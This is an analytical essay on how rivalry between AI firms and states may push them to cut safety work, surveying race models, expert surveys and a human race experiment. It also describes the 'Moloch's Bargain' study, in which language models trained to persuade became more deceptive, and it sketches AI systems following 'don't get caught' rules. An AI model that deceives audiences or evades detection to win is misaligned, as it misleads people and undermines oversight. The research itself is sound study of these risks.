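# How rivalry between states and firms could make AI systems hostile or destabilising

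## The claim and the steps it depends on

A small number of companies and governments build the most capable AI systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other American developers compete for customers and investors, with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek close behind. The American and Chinese governments want the military and economic advantages that AI may bring. In an AI race like this one, each developer or state gains from building more capable AI before its rivals do. They compete to have the best frontier model. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

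The claim is that competition and conflict between the groups that build AI change what the systems aim at and how people use them, and that these changes harm outsiders or make conflict more likely. This is narrower than the general fear of advanced AI, much of which does not depend on a race. Even a lone, careful laboratory could find that its system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. If the claim is right, better engineering at any one company will not be enough, because much of the trouble comes from how companies and states deal with one another. Agreements among rivals would be a heavy burden and prevent little if the claim is wrong.

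A hostile AI system acts against people or groups, either by its maker's design or against its maker's wishes. A destabilising system makes conflict, escalation or a seizure of power more likely through its existence or use, whatever its own aims. Neither term implies malice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that even a catastrophe on the largest scale would require no consciousness or wish to harm, since a badly specified objective or a reckless deployment could be enough.

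The third term, distortion, has a working definition here, not one that is standard in the field. It means the difference between the system a maker builds or uses and the one it would have chosen if the same rules bound its rivals. Identifying distortion therefore requires a comparison with a hypothetical situation in which a company that tests for three extra months knows its competitors must do the same. If the company would skip the tests even then, rivalry is not why it skips them now. Distortion is measured against the maker's own preference, not the public good, so a ruthless maker without competitors can build a terrible system with no distortion. Distortion can also be harmless, or even welcome, since competition pushes companies to make cheaper and more useful products than they otherwise would.

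### Five steps

For rivalry to produce a hostile or destabilising system, five things have to hold.

1. Stakes: being ahead is worth a great deal to each party.
2. Trade-off: some trait that makes a system safer for everyone costs its builder speed, revenue or power.
3. No binding agreement: no party can make the others bear that cost as well.
4. Effect on the system: the resulting choices change the system's goals, its permissions (what it may do without asking a person), its testing or its use.
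5. Harm: outsiders suffer, or conflict becomes likelier.

The second step involves what economists call an externality, a harm from one party's choice that falls on others, so the chooser gives it too little weight. Factory smoke is the usual example. Similarly, a developer that releases an undertested model collects the early revenue, while strangers bear most of the damage if the model helps somebody break into a hospital's computers. A monopolist can also create externalities, but competition gives firms a further reason not to reduce them. A firm that pays for a smoke filter loses sales to a firm that does not, so even an owner who cares about the neighbours may leave the filter off.

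Inside a country, a legislature can remove that penalty by imposing the filter on everyone. Between countries this is much harder because no legitimate authority stands above governments to impose a common rule (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019, *Thinking About Risks From AI*). States therefore face a security dilemma, in which one state's measures for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond in kind. For example, a government might buy AI software that tracks missile launchers and submarines, purely to guard against surprise attack. A neighbour whose deterrent depends on hiding such weapons cannot tell whether the software is meant for defence or for a first strike. It may build more missiles or plan to fire them sooner in a crisis, which leaves both states less secure even if neither has aggressive intentions.

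Each of the five steps needs its own evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki make this point about arguments that AI could cause human extinction, where support for one link in a causal chain is easily mistaken for support for the whole chain. It applies equally to less extreme outcomes. An executive's admission that a competitor forced an early release would be good evidence for the first three steps, but it would not show whether the model behaved differently as a result or whether it hurt anyone.

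### Neglect and design

Rivalry can make an AI system harmful through neglect or by design. In the first case, developers do less safety work than they would all prefer, and something goes wrong that nobody wanted. In the second, somebody builds a system to serve one group against another, and the harm comes from the system working as planned. The maker may hide the design, for example by giving the system a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group against its other users.

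A fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018 illustrates neglect. Commentators first blamed the car's vision software. As Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount, investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking system to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched it off. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

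A rule requiring every test car to keep its emergency brake on would have dealt with the first worry, since every company's cars would have stopped for obstacles that weren't there. It would have done less about the second, which concerned careers inside Uber and the whole unit's poor market prospects. So rivalry contributed, but the crash does not show that it was necessary.

On the design route, the same article quotes Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense. Work thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did, and if their "machine speed" put American forces at an operational disadvantage. He was in a position to know, and he comes close to describing distortion, since the buyer would rather not have the weapon but would buy it because of what a rival might do.

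When a criminal uses a chatbot to write fraudulent emails, the use is hostile and people lose money, but the criminal's choice doesn't depend on a race between developers. The case therefore falls outside the claim, unless the developer had a filter that would have stopped the emails and left it out to match a competitor's release date. It would then count as neglect, even though the criminal carried out the last step.

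An accident could also happen at a developer with no rivals. A state laboratory with a monopoly could misjudge what its model is aiming at, and the model could then damage the power grid. That system would be misaligned and hostile without any distortion from rivalry. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) puts accidents inside organisations in a separate category from the AI race, and cites Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as precedents. The wrecked grid would look the same whether or not a competitor had hurried the laboratory, so we couldn't tell from the damage alone what had caused it.

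A drone swarm that an army commissions to hunt enemy soldiers is hostile by design, and quite possibly destabilising too. It involves distortion only if the buyer would have preferred to go without, as Work's Pentagon would have. A government that wanted the swarm for conquest, or for use against its own citizens, would buy it even if every other state had given up such weapons.

A chatbot tuned to hold people's attention is harder to classify. If the tuning works against users, for instance by feeding a dependence, the system is hostile to them in the sense above, even though nobody meant them harm. It partly fits both routes, because the maker designs for attention and neglects what that attention does to people. But attention brings in money even without competitors, so a monopolist might tune just as hard. The only tuning that counts as distortion is whatever the company would give up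 if it knew its rivals had to give it up too.

### Where the idea comes from

In early 2019, most discussion of AI risk divided dangers into misuse, where a person uses the technology to do harm, and accidents, where the technology behaves in ways nobody intended. The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that this division focuses all the attention on the last step in the causal chain. They proposed a third perspective, which they called structural. If the level of risk would stay about the same with a decent user in place of the malicious one, or a careful engineer in place of the careless one, the cause lies in the situation rather than the person. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set it off.

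In their account, competition shapes AI, as in the Uber crash, and AI also shapes competition, as in the missile-tracking example. For the second, they draw on a disputed reading of the First World War, in which Europe's railways helped to bring on and widen the war because their interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. On this reading, the railways are roughly what a destabilising system looks like, even though the trains ran exactly as intended.

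Structural risk overlaps with other categories. The Uber crash was both an accident and a product of incentives, and *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, concedes that a class of risks defined by how much structure matters would have vague boundaries. Structural causes also don't excuse the people or firms involved. In a discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah remarks that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Neglect under competitive pressure falls between those two descriptions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) drops the separate category for races and treats competition as an amplifier that makes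 misuse, misalignment and slower social damage more likely and more severe. This seems the better classification, because a race is a cause of harm rather than a type of harm.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave the AI race a full chapter in 2023, ten years after a formal model had set out the trade-off between speed and safety. In the half on military competition, they give a hypothetical example in which leaders estimate that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of them, possibly leading to extinction, while refraining carries a 99 percent chance of losing a war. If loss of control always meant extinction and the weapons removed the danger of defeat, a leader who weighed only those two outcomes should go ahead unless extinction was about ten times as bad as defeat (0.99 ÷ 0.10 = 9.9). If the enemy reasons the same way and the two programmes fail independently,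 the chance that at least one side loses control is 19 percent (1 − 0.9²). Both sides then have the weapons, so neither gains the advantage that justified the risk.

The argument about firms relies on examples from older industries. Ford, under pressure from imported cars, planned to design and build the Pinto in 25 months and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in rear collisions. Boeing was hurrying to compete with Airbus when it introduced the flight-control software behind two crashes that killed 346 people. The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal is weaker evidence, because the plant's owner cut maintenance and training as profits fell, which a company can do without racing a competitor.

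The chapter also describes how the fourth step could happen without anyone deciding on it. Developers copy and extend the systems that succeed. An AI that follows the rule "never break the law" has fewer options than one that follows "don't get caught", so the second may earn more and spread where detection is hard. A similar process, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "survival of the most addictive", shaped recommendation algorithms on social media. They also give their view that unchecked AI races, which rivals fail to end by agreement, are the most likely route to a disaster from which humanity could not recover. The industrial precedents don't support so strong a claim, because they ended in lawsuits and local disasters.

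### What experts made of it in late 2025

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings with reasons, read one another's answers and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed them all. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity for the period to 2030. The top level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like privacy and democratic norms.

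Competitive dynamics shared the highest average severity with two other risks:

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
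| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |

The last column gives the figures for a scenario in which governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to address the risks. Competitive dynamics is the lowest of the four, which might mean that the experts think races are comparatively easy to calm. One expert wrote as much, suggesting that developers could form a mutual insurance company and police each other through it, but was less sure about rivalry between states. Another expected firms to release models even when they privately thought serious harm was probable, as car and chemical makers had done. Saeri and colleagues caution that their design cannot show whether a figure fell because experts thought the risk was tractable or because a high number has more room to fall.

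The 16.6 percent figure should be discounted, or at least given wide error bars. Only the 68 participants who claimed expertise in competitive dynamics were eligible to rate it, and people who study a danger professionally tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than experienced forecasters do. When all 272 participants picked the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices. However, the study's definition covers developers and states that rush and release "unsafe and error-prone systems", which is the neglect route. Weapons that work as planned come under another heading, so the figure probably understates the risk the experts would attribute to rivalry as a whole. The rows can't be added together, because a race that ends in a cyberattack could count under both headings.

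The table includes power centralisation because the absence of rivals is also dangerous. It can lead to concentration of power, where a few actors hold decisive economic, military or political power that others can no longer check. A state, firm or person in that position could turn AI against everyone else, with no competitor to expose the abuse or resist it.

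## The race model of 2013 and its successors

Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of the first three steps of the claim (stakes, trade-off and no binding agreement). With a model, they can compare developers who race with the same developers under a common rule, which history doesn't allow. But the models reduce harm to a probability, and none of them represents the goals a system acquires. They can therefore show how much risk rivalry adds, but not whether the result would be a hostile system or an ordinary accident.

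### The 2013 model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ. Each then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

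µ, the range of the teams' capabilities, determines how much a team can gain by skimping on safety. Full precautions lower a team's score by one point. If capabilities range over ten points, dropping those precautions rarely changes who wins, but if they range over a tenth of a point, the winner depends almost entirely on which teams take precautions.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

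In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The teams are all in the same position, so they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. To find s, we can consider one team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, because capabilities lie evenly over a range of width µ.
2. Its own win is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se. The expected gain from the cut is therefore ε × se/µ.
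3. It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The expected loss is ε/n.

When µ is below en, the gain and loss from cutting safety balance at s = µ/(en). When µ is en or more, cutting safety never leaves a team better off, so every team chooses s = 1. Safety doesn't fall to zero because the benefit of beating a rival is se, which shrinks as all the teams lower s.

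With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose s = 1/2, so the risk of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, each chooses s = 1/5, and the risk rises to 80 percent. All of this risk is distortion, because every team cuts precautions by the same amount and the most capable team still wins, as it would have if everyone had taken full precautions. A rule holding every team to s = 1 would remove the risk without changing the winner.

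If every team knows every team's capability, only the top two teams matter, and ∆ is the gap between them. When the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to s − ∆, which is also its expected payoff from doing so. If it holds back, it expects s(1 − e) from the leader's success. Holding back is at least as good when s is at most ∆/e, so the leader chooses ∆/e, or 1 if ∆/e is larger than 1. With µ = 1 and e = 1, the leader's safety equals its lead. The average lead is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five, so the average risk is 67 percent and 83 percent respectively.

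In the remaining case, each team knows its own capability x and nobody else's. The equilibrium is s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so stronger teams take more care. The formulas give these risks of disaster at µ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
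| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

### Why more information raises the risk

A team that knows nothing about capabilities has to choose one safety level for every race it might face. If it cuts corners on safety, it bears the extra risk every time it wins, even though it would have won most of those races anyway. When capabilities are public, the leader knows when the runner-up is close enough to overtake it, and has to cut corners only then. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, uninformed teams both take full precautions, but informed teams do so only when the leader is at least half a point ahead in capability, which happens a quarter of the time.

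When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk of disaster. A strong team expects to win and has little reason to gamble, so only weak teams take large risks. A weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which becomes less likely with each extra team. But each extra competitor also makes a team of a given capability cut more corners on safety. At µ = 1 and e = 0.5 this second effect is larger, and the risk rises from 56 percent with two teams to 72 percent with five. At µ = 5, where capability counts for much more than corner-cutting, the risk falls from 3 percent to 1.3 percent.

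Armstrong and colleagues recommended steering research towards approaches in which taking risks gives a team little advantage, building trust between teams, and merging them. Merging reduces the number of teams (n) and probably the enmity between them (e), but the model leaves out the danger of having only a few developers. They also thought that AI research in 2013 was close to the no-information case, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which route would work. Developers now publish test scores with each new AI model, so the public-information case, which is more dangerous in the race model, describes the present better.

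### Racing at a loss

In the 2013 model, winning never leaves a team worse off than staying out. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) drops that restriction. In its model, firms try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could do a wide range of mental tasks at or above human level, and each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they devote more of them to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster if it arrives.

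Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda as explaining that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

The same cutoff determines whether extra resources help. More resources per firm always bring AGI forward. In a market with few firms, extra resources can also make AGI safer, because each firm then has enough for both speed and safety. Past the cutoff, they make disaster more likely. Restricting access to computing power could therefore reduce safety where there are few competitors. Dziuda suggests first limiting the number of firms and then giving those that remain more support.

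Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may call for regulation because a common rule would relieve the pressure on them to keep up. A maker whose system suffers from distortion would want such a rule because it would also bind its rivals. But a large firm might ask for the same rule to keep newcomers out, so the request alone is weak evidence of a firm's motive.

In an even bleaker model by Tan, two players decide when to deploy a risky technology, and a catastrophe would harm both equally, whoever caused it. The harm therefore cancels out when a player compares going first with letting the other go first, so increasing it doesn't deter either player. It only enlarges what Tan calls the "suicide region", the set of conditions in which rational players deploy although the expected result is a loss.

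### Racing and pacing over time

Real developers can change their pace, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms that can revise their speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances on its own at a fixed rate g, slower than a firm at full speed. Whenever the more capable firm's capability is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

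Racing means advancing at full speed forever. In the simplest case, where two firms are level with each other and with safety, pacing means advancing only as fast as safety does. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would give racing from that starting point the same value it actually has.

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing.
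- Between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing, whatever the state of play, is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The lower boundary, (1 − g)(α − β), is how much faster the firms' profits grow when both race than when both pace. When the hazard is below this boundary, both firms prefer racing together, and neither would want a rule requiring both to pace. Their racing therefore isn't a distortion, even if it is very bad for outsiders. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as the cost of disaster, and they note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also cared about wider losses.

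Distortion arises in the middle range, where both firms would be better off pacing but each races if it expects the other to race. In one example, the effective hazard is 0.9 and one firm has a small lead. If its rival will race regardless, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing until the rival catches up and 0.3448 by racing at once. The leader therefore races, for a gain of about 1.5 percent.

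Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient firms all favour pacing, but none guarantees it. Racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as a firm at full speed. If capabilities start far ahead of safety, the leader would have to wait so long for safety to catch up that it prefers to keep racing, even under the strategy that produces pacing from a level start.

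Greater danger therefore makes firms race less intensely in Fudenberg and Koh's model but does not deter the players in Tan's. The models differ in what a firm can do about the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the risk depends on the most capable firm, so a leader can reduce it by stopping, at least until its rival catches up. In Tan's, a player that holds back lets its rival move first and is exposed to the same loss. Fudenberg and Koh's model seems to fit better when one developer is clearly ahead, and Tan's when several could take the same dangerous step within weeks of each other.

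### Secrecy and monitoring

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that develop models internally and reveal them only after a lag, L. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival sees anything. If the hazard is too low, pacing fails even without a lag, and if it is high enough, pacing can survive any lag. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. They suggest that companies could shorten the lag by each hosting an outside evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models.

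This seems to contradict the 2013 result. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when they know nothing about each other, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is easier when firms can see each other's progress. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about what competitors learn and whether they can respond. In the 2013 model, a team learns how capable its rivals are and chooses its safety level once, so it can use the information only to judge whether cutting corners is worth the risk. In the 2026 model, a firm learns what its rival has been doing and can speed up in response. The prospect of that response makes cheating less attractive, but only if firms can see what their rivals are doing.

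AI developers release models repeatedly and adjust their plans in response to one another, so the 2026 assumption fits most of the race better. The 2013 assumption would fit a final stretch so short that a developer that found a rival close behind could do little except skip its remaining tests. Monitoring might therefore help for years but do harm in the last few weeks. Neither model covers both phases, but an agreement to share information would have to work in both.

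### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, expresses the difference between racing and coordination in dates. He models three developers going through a takeoff period, which starts with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three have at stake. A one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize by about 2.5.

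Delay gives safety research time to accumulate. Gan calculates how much accumulated hazard (roughly, the monthly chances of catastrophe added together) a month of delay must remove before a developer will accept it. If a common rule delays every developer, nobody loses ground, and the only loss is from profits arriving later, which he sets at 0.25 percent a month. A racing developer that delays alone also lowers its odds of winning the prize, which adds a loss of 2.5 percent, for a total of 2.75 percent. Because it counts only a third of the hazard its own speed creates, the month must remove three times that total, or about 8.3 percent. The general formula is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of developers, r the monthly discount rate, κ the advantage from a month's head start and π the prize's share of everything at stake.

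With these values, racing developers put half of their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 5.8 percent. The risk from racing rises with the number of competitors, from 53 percent with two developers to 81 percent with four or five.

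Gan took two of his inputs, the 18 months and the 75 percent, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed the 50 percent research share and set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would choose it. He describes his numbers as illustrative, not as estimates. When he starts from a racing risk of 25 percent, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, a much smaller gain.

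The 69-month figure warrants even more caution. The best common rule in the model puts 0.06 percent of computing power into capability research, which is close to a ban. Takeoff still finishes in under six years because the total stock of computing power doubles every six months, growing nearly 3,000-fold by the end. Developers who had almost stopped capability research would probably buy fewer chips than that. The payoffs also leave out income from customers during the wait, so the figure indicates the direction of a common rule's effect but not how long a real one would last.

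Gan also separates the two forces behind the race: the commercial contest and developers' failure to count all the hazard they create. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If developers already count all the hazard, removing the contest closes only 39 percent. The average of the two figures is 65 percent, and it falls to 44 percent when the racing risk starts at 25 percent. The two forces reinforce each other, so the race should not be blamed on either alone.

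One developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all. If one of the three slows to the coordinated share, the other two ease off from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. This reduction is 27 percent of what the common rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, as described by UChicago Harris, is more hopeful, since competitors respond to a credible promise of caution by slowing down too. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what they keep anyway, and by speeding up if it is small. His baseline is exactly on the boundary between the two.

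Complete openness would do as well as the common rule if every developer published every capability finding immediately. They would all work from the same frontier, so nobody could get ahead. Each would also bear all the hazard its research added, in the same proportion as it gained from the progress. But in practice developers publish late and leave things out, and developers abroad can read what they publish. Gan's model omits foreign rivals, which is a serious gap if the race between countries is the one that matters.

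Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that covers safety controls and audits but not speed. In his model the accord doesn't slow the race, because each developer gains as much as before from moving faster. Audits could still reduce the risk by getting developers to do more safety work. If they raised the share of computing power spent on safety from 5 to 25 percent, racing developers would put the remaining 75 percent into capability research, and the risk would fall to 53.6 percent. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, it would be 4.1 percent. Gan's conclusion concerns only incentives, and his model can't show how well the audits would work.

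### People in a laboratory race

The models assume calculating players, so Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how real people play in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants, and 340 completed the experiment. Each participant played a company competing with one other to develop a technology. In every round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development.

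Choosing Safe moved a player forward one step, and choosing Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. Against a Safe opponent it earned 2.4 points, compared with 1 for Safe, and against an Unsafe opponent it earned 2, compared with 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and after each later one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split them. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the treatment.

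Over the expected nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. In the 10 percent treatment, two who always chose Unsafe would expect to earn more than that, so racing resembles Fudenberg and Koh's low-risk range, where the firms do not want to be restrained. In the 90 percent treatment, they would expect only a small fraction of the 59 points.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the prediction that people would play Safe more often at 90 percent than at 60 percent. They found no difference (an effect of 0.03 standard deviations, with 105 and 136 participants). A gambling task designed to measure appetite for risk didn't predict who would choose Unsafe. The 10 percent treatment, which they added later, produced more Unsafe play than the other two, by 0.34 and 0.32 standard deviations. One figure caption in the paper states the opposite, but the regression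 coefficients and the discussion support this result.

The findings about rivals come from unplanned, exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when the opponent had just chosen it. The size of this effect depends on the method. For a player who had just played Safe, one type of regression gave an odds ratio of 1.9. Another, which allowed for lasting differences between pairs, gave 1.3, narrowly short of statistical significance.

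The title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe choices has weaker support. Each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but only when both players had just played Safe. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.11). After a player's own Unsafe move, being ahead was, if anything, associated with slightly more Unsafe play.

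To interpret the results, the researchers simulated a population with four simple strategies. When selection was strong, the most successful strategy at a maximum risk of 10 percent was to always play Unsafe. At 60 percent it was to open with Unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90 percent it was to open with Safe and then copy. Fitting the actual data required weak selection and a lot of random behaviour, so the simulation is only a rough guide to why people played as they did.

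It is doubtful how much of this carries over to OpenAI or DeepSeek. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether rivalry distorted their choices. That would require comparing those choices with what the same people would have done alone or under a common rule. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment also left out the harm to others that is central to the AI debate. Company boards also have regulators, reputations and months to think. The most useful result is probably that participants tended to answer Unsafe with Unsafe. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing depends on firms expecting that kind of reply, and the experiment is some evidence that people respond that way.

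### Does safety have to cost speed?

In the 2013 model, a developer's score is c − s, so each unit of safety lowers it by a full unit. One objection is that some safety measures also make an AI system more attractive to customers. A system that follows instructions reliably is both easier to control and more useful, and a bank may refuse to buy one that invents facts. If customers reward precautions, the developer recovers part of what it loses by taking them.

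Armstrong and colleagues didn't include this possibility, but their algebra can accommodate it. If each unit of safety lowers a team's score by k units, with k between 0 and 1, a cut of ε in safety raises the chance of winning by only kε/µ, and the no-information equilibrium becomes s = µ/(ken). Since k and e appear only as a product, halving k has the same effect as halving enmity. With µ = 1 and e = 1, halving k from 1 to 1/2 reduces the risk from 50 percent to zero for two teams, and from 80 to 60 percent for five. With public information and two teams, the risk falls from 67 to 42 percent. If safety doesn't lower the score at all, everyone takes full precautions and the race does no harm. The objection is therefore strong, but its strength depends on how much safety lowers a team's score.

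Some precautions put a developer at more of a disadvantage than others. Making a system reliable may be no disadvantage at all, or even be profitable, whereas three extra months of testing delay its release by three months. A race would leave the profitable precautions in place and remove the ones that hold a developer back. A developer could therefore be right that most of its safety work is good for business and still face heavy pressure to cut the rest, which might include the tests most likely to reveal a dangerous model.

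The newer models depend instead on the assumption that developers can make safer systems by waiting. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms spend nothing on safety because safety research advances without them. Gan assumes that half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated computing power. Both models still produce a damaging race because a cautious developer loses time. Gan points out that if safety research taught developers nothing, extra months would only prolong everyone's exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule wouldn't slow development.

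In his baseline, each month of safety research reduces the danger at every later stage by about 8 percent. He got that rate by fitting the model to another judgement of the AI Futures Project, that government limits on risk would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. If the true rate is much lower, the case for slowing down is much weaker, whatever rivals do.

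## Language models trained to win customers, votes and attention

The race models leave out the fourth step of the claim, the effect on the system itself. El and Zou (2025) tested this step in *Moloch's Bargain* by training language models to win over an audience and then counting how often their messages were misleading. Moloch was an ancient god said to have demanded child sacrifice. The blogger Scott Alexander took the name from an Allen Ginsberg poem and used it for traps in which competitors all give up something they value (Language Log, *"Moloch's bargain"?*).

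### The experiment

El and Zou used two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which anyone can download and retrain. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign speeches for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. El and Zou instructed the models to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source text.

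OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two messages about the same product, candidate or story, wrote down some thoughts, and chose which message would get its purchase, vote or like.

The experiment compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two messages from the same source text and the audience votes between them. The researchers then train the model to reproduce the winning message and the reasoning it wrote beforehand. Text feedback also trains the model to predict what each of the 20 characters thought of both messages. El and Zou hoped this would teach it which parts of a message worked.

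To measure deception, El and Zou gave each message and its source text to a larger model, GPT-4o, with a yes-or-no question. For sales pitches, the question used wording from American consumer law on unfair and deceptive practices. For speeches and posts, "disinformation" meant any number or statistic that the source text didn't contain. This test is crude because it counts harmless rounding as disinformation and misses lies that contain no numbers. They also used GPT-4o to check the speeches for populist language and the posts for encouragement of unsafe acts. When they checked 20 answers to each question by hand, they mostly agreed with GPT-4o, although it missed four of the ten posts that they judged to encourage unsafe acts.

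### Results and base rates

The headline results are 6.3 percent more sales with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing, 4.9 percent more votes with 22.3 percent more disinformation, and 7.5 percent more engagement with 188.6 percent more disinformation. The gains and the increases in deception use different scales. The gains are percentage points above an even split when the audience had to choose between a trained and an untrained model's message, so a gain of 7.5 percent means that the trained model won 57.5 percent of these contests. The characters in the audience couldn't decline to buy anything, so the figures don't predict real sales.

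The increases in deception are relative to low base rates. The 188.6 percent increase in posts with invented figures was a rise from 1.66 to 4.79 percent of all posts, or about 31 more posts per thousand.

Only the social media pair describes a single trained model. The sales pair combines Llama's gain under one training method with its deception under the other, and the election pair combines Llama's votes with Qwen's disinformation. The table keeps each model with its own results:

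| Task | Model and method | Contests won | Flagged before | Flagged after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Sales | Qwen, rejection | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57.1% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
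| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

The sales result is the weakest of the three. El and Zou had GPT-4o check each set of pitches three times. For Llama with text feedback, GPT-4o flagged the same share after training as before (2.54 percent) in the second and third runs, so the whole 14 percent increase comes from the first run. Qwen's pitches became more deceptive, but the training hardly helped it sell. The social media result for Qwen is much more reliable, since the rate of invented figures nearly tripled in every run.

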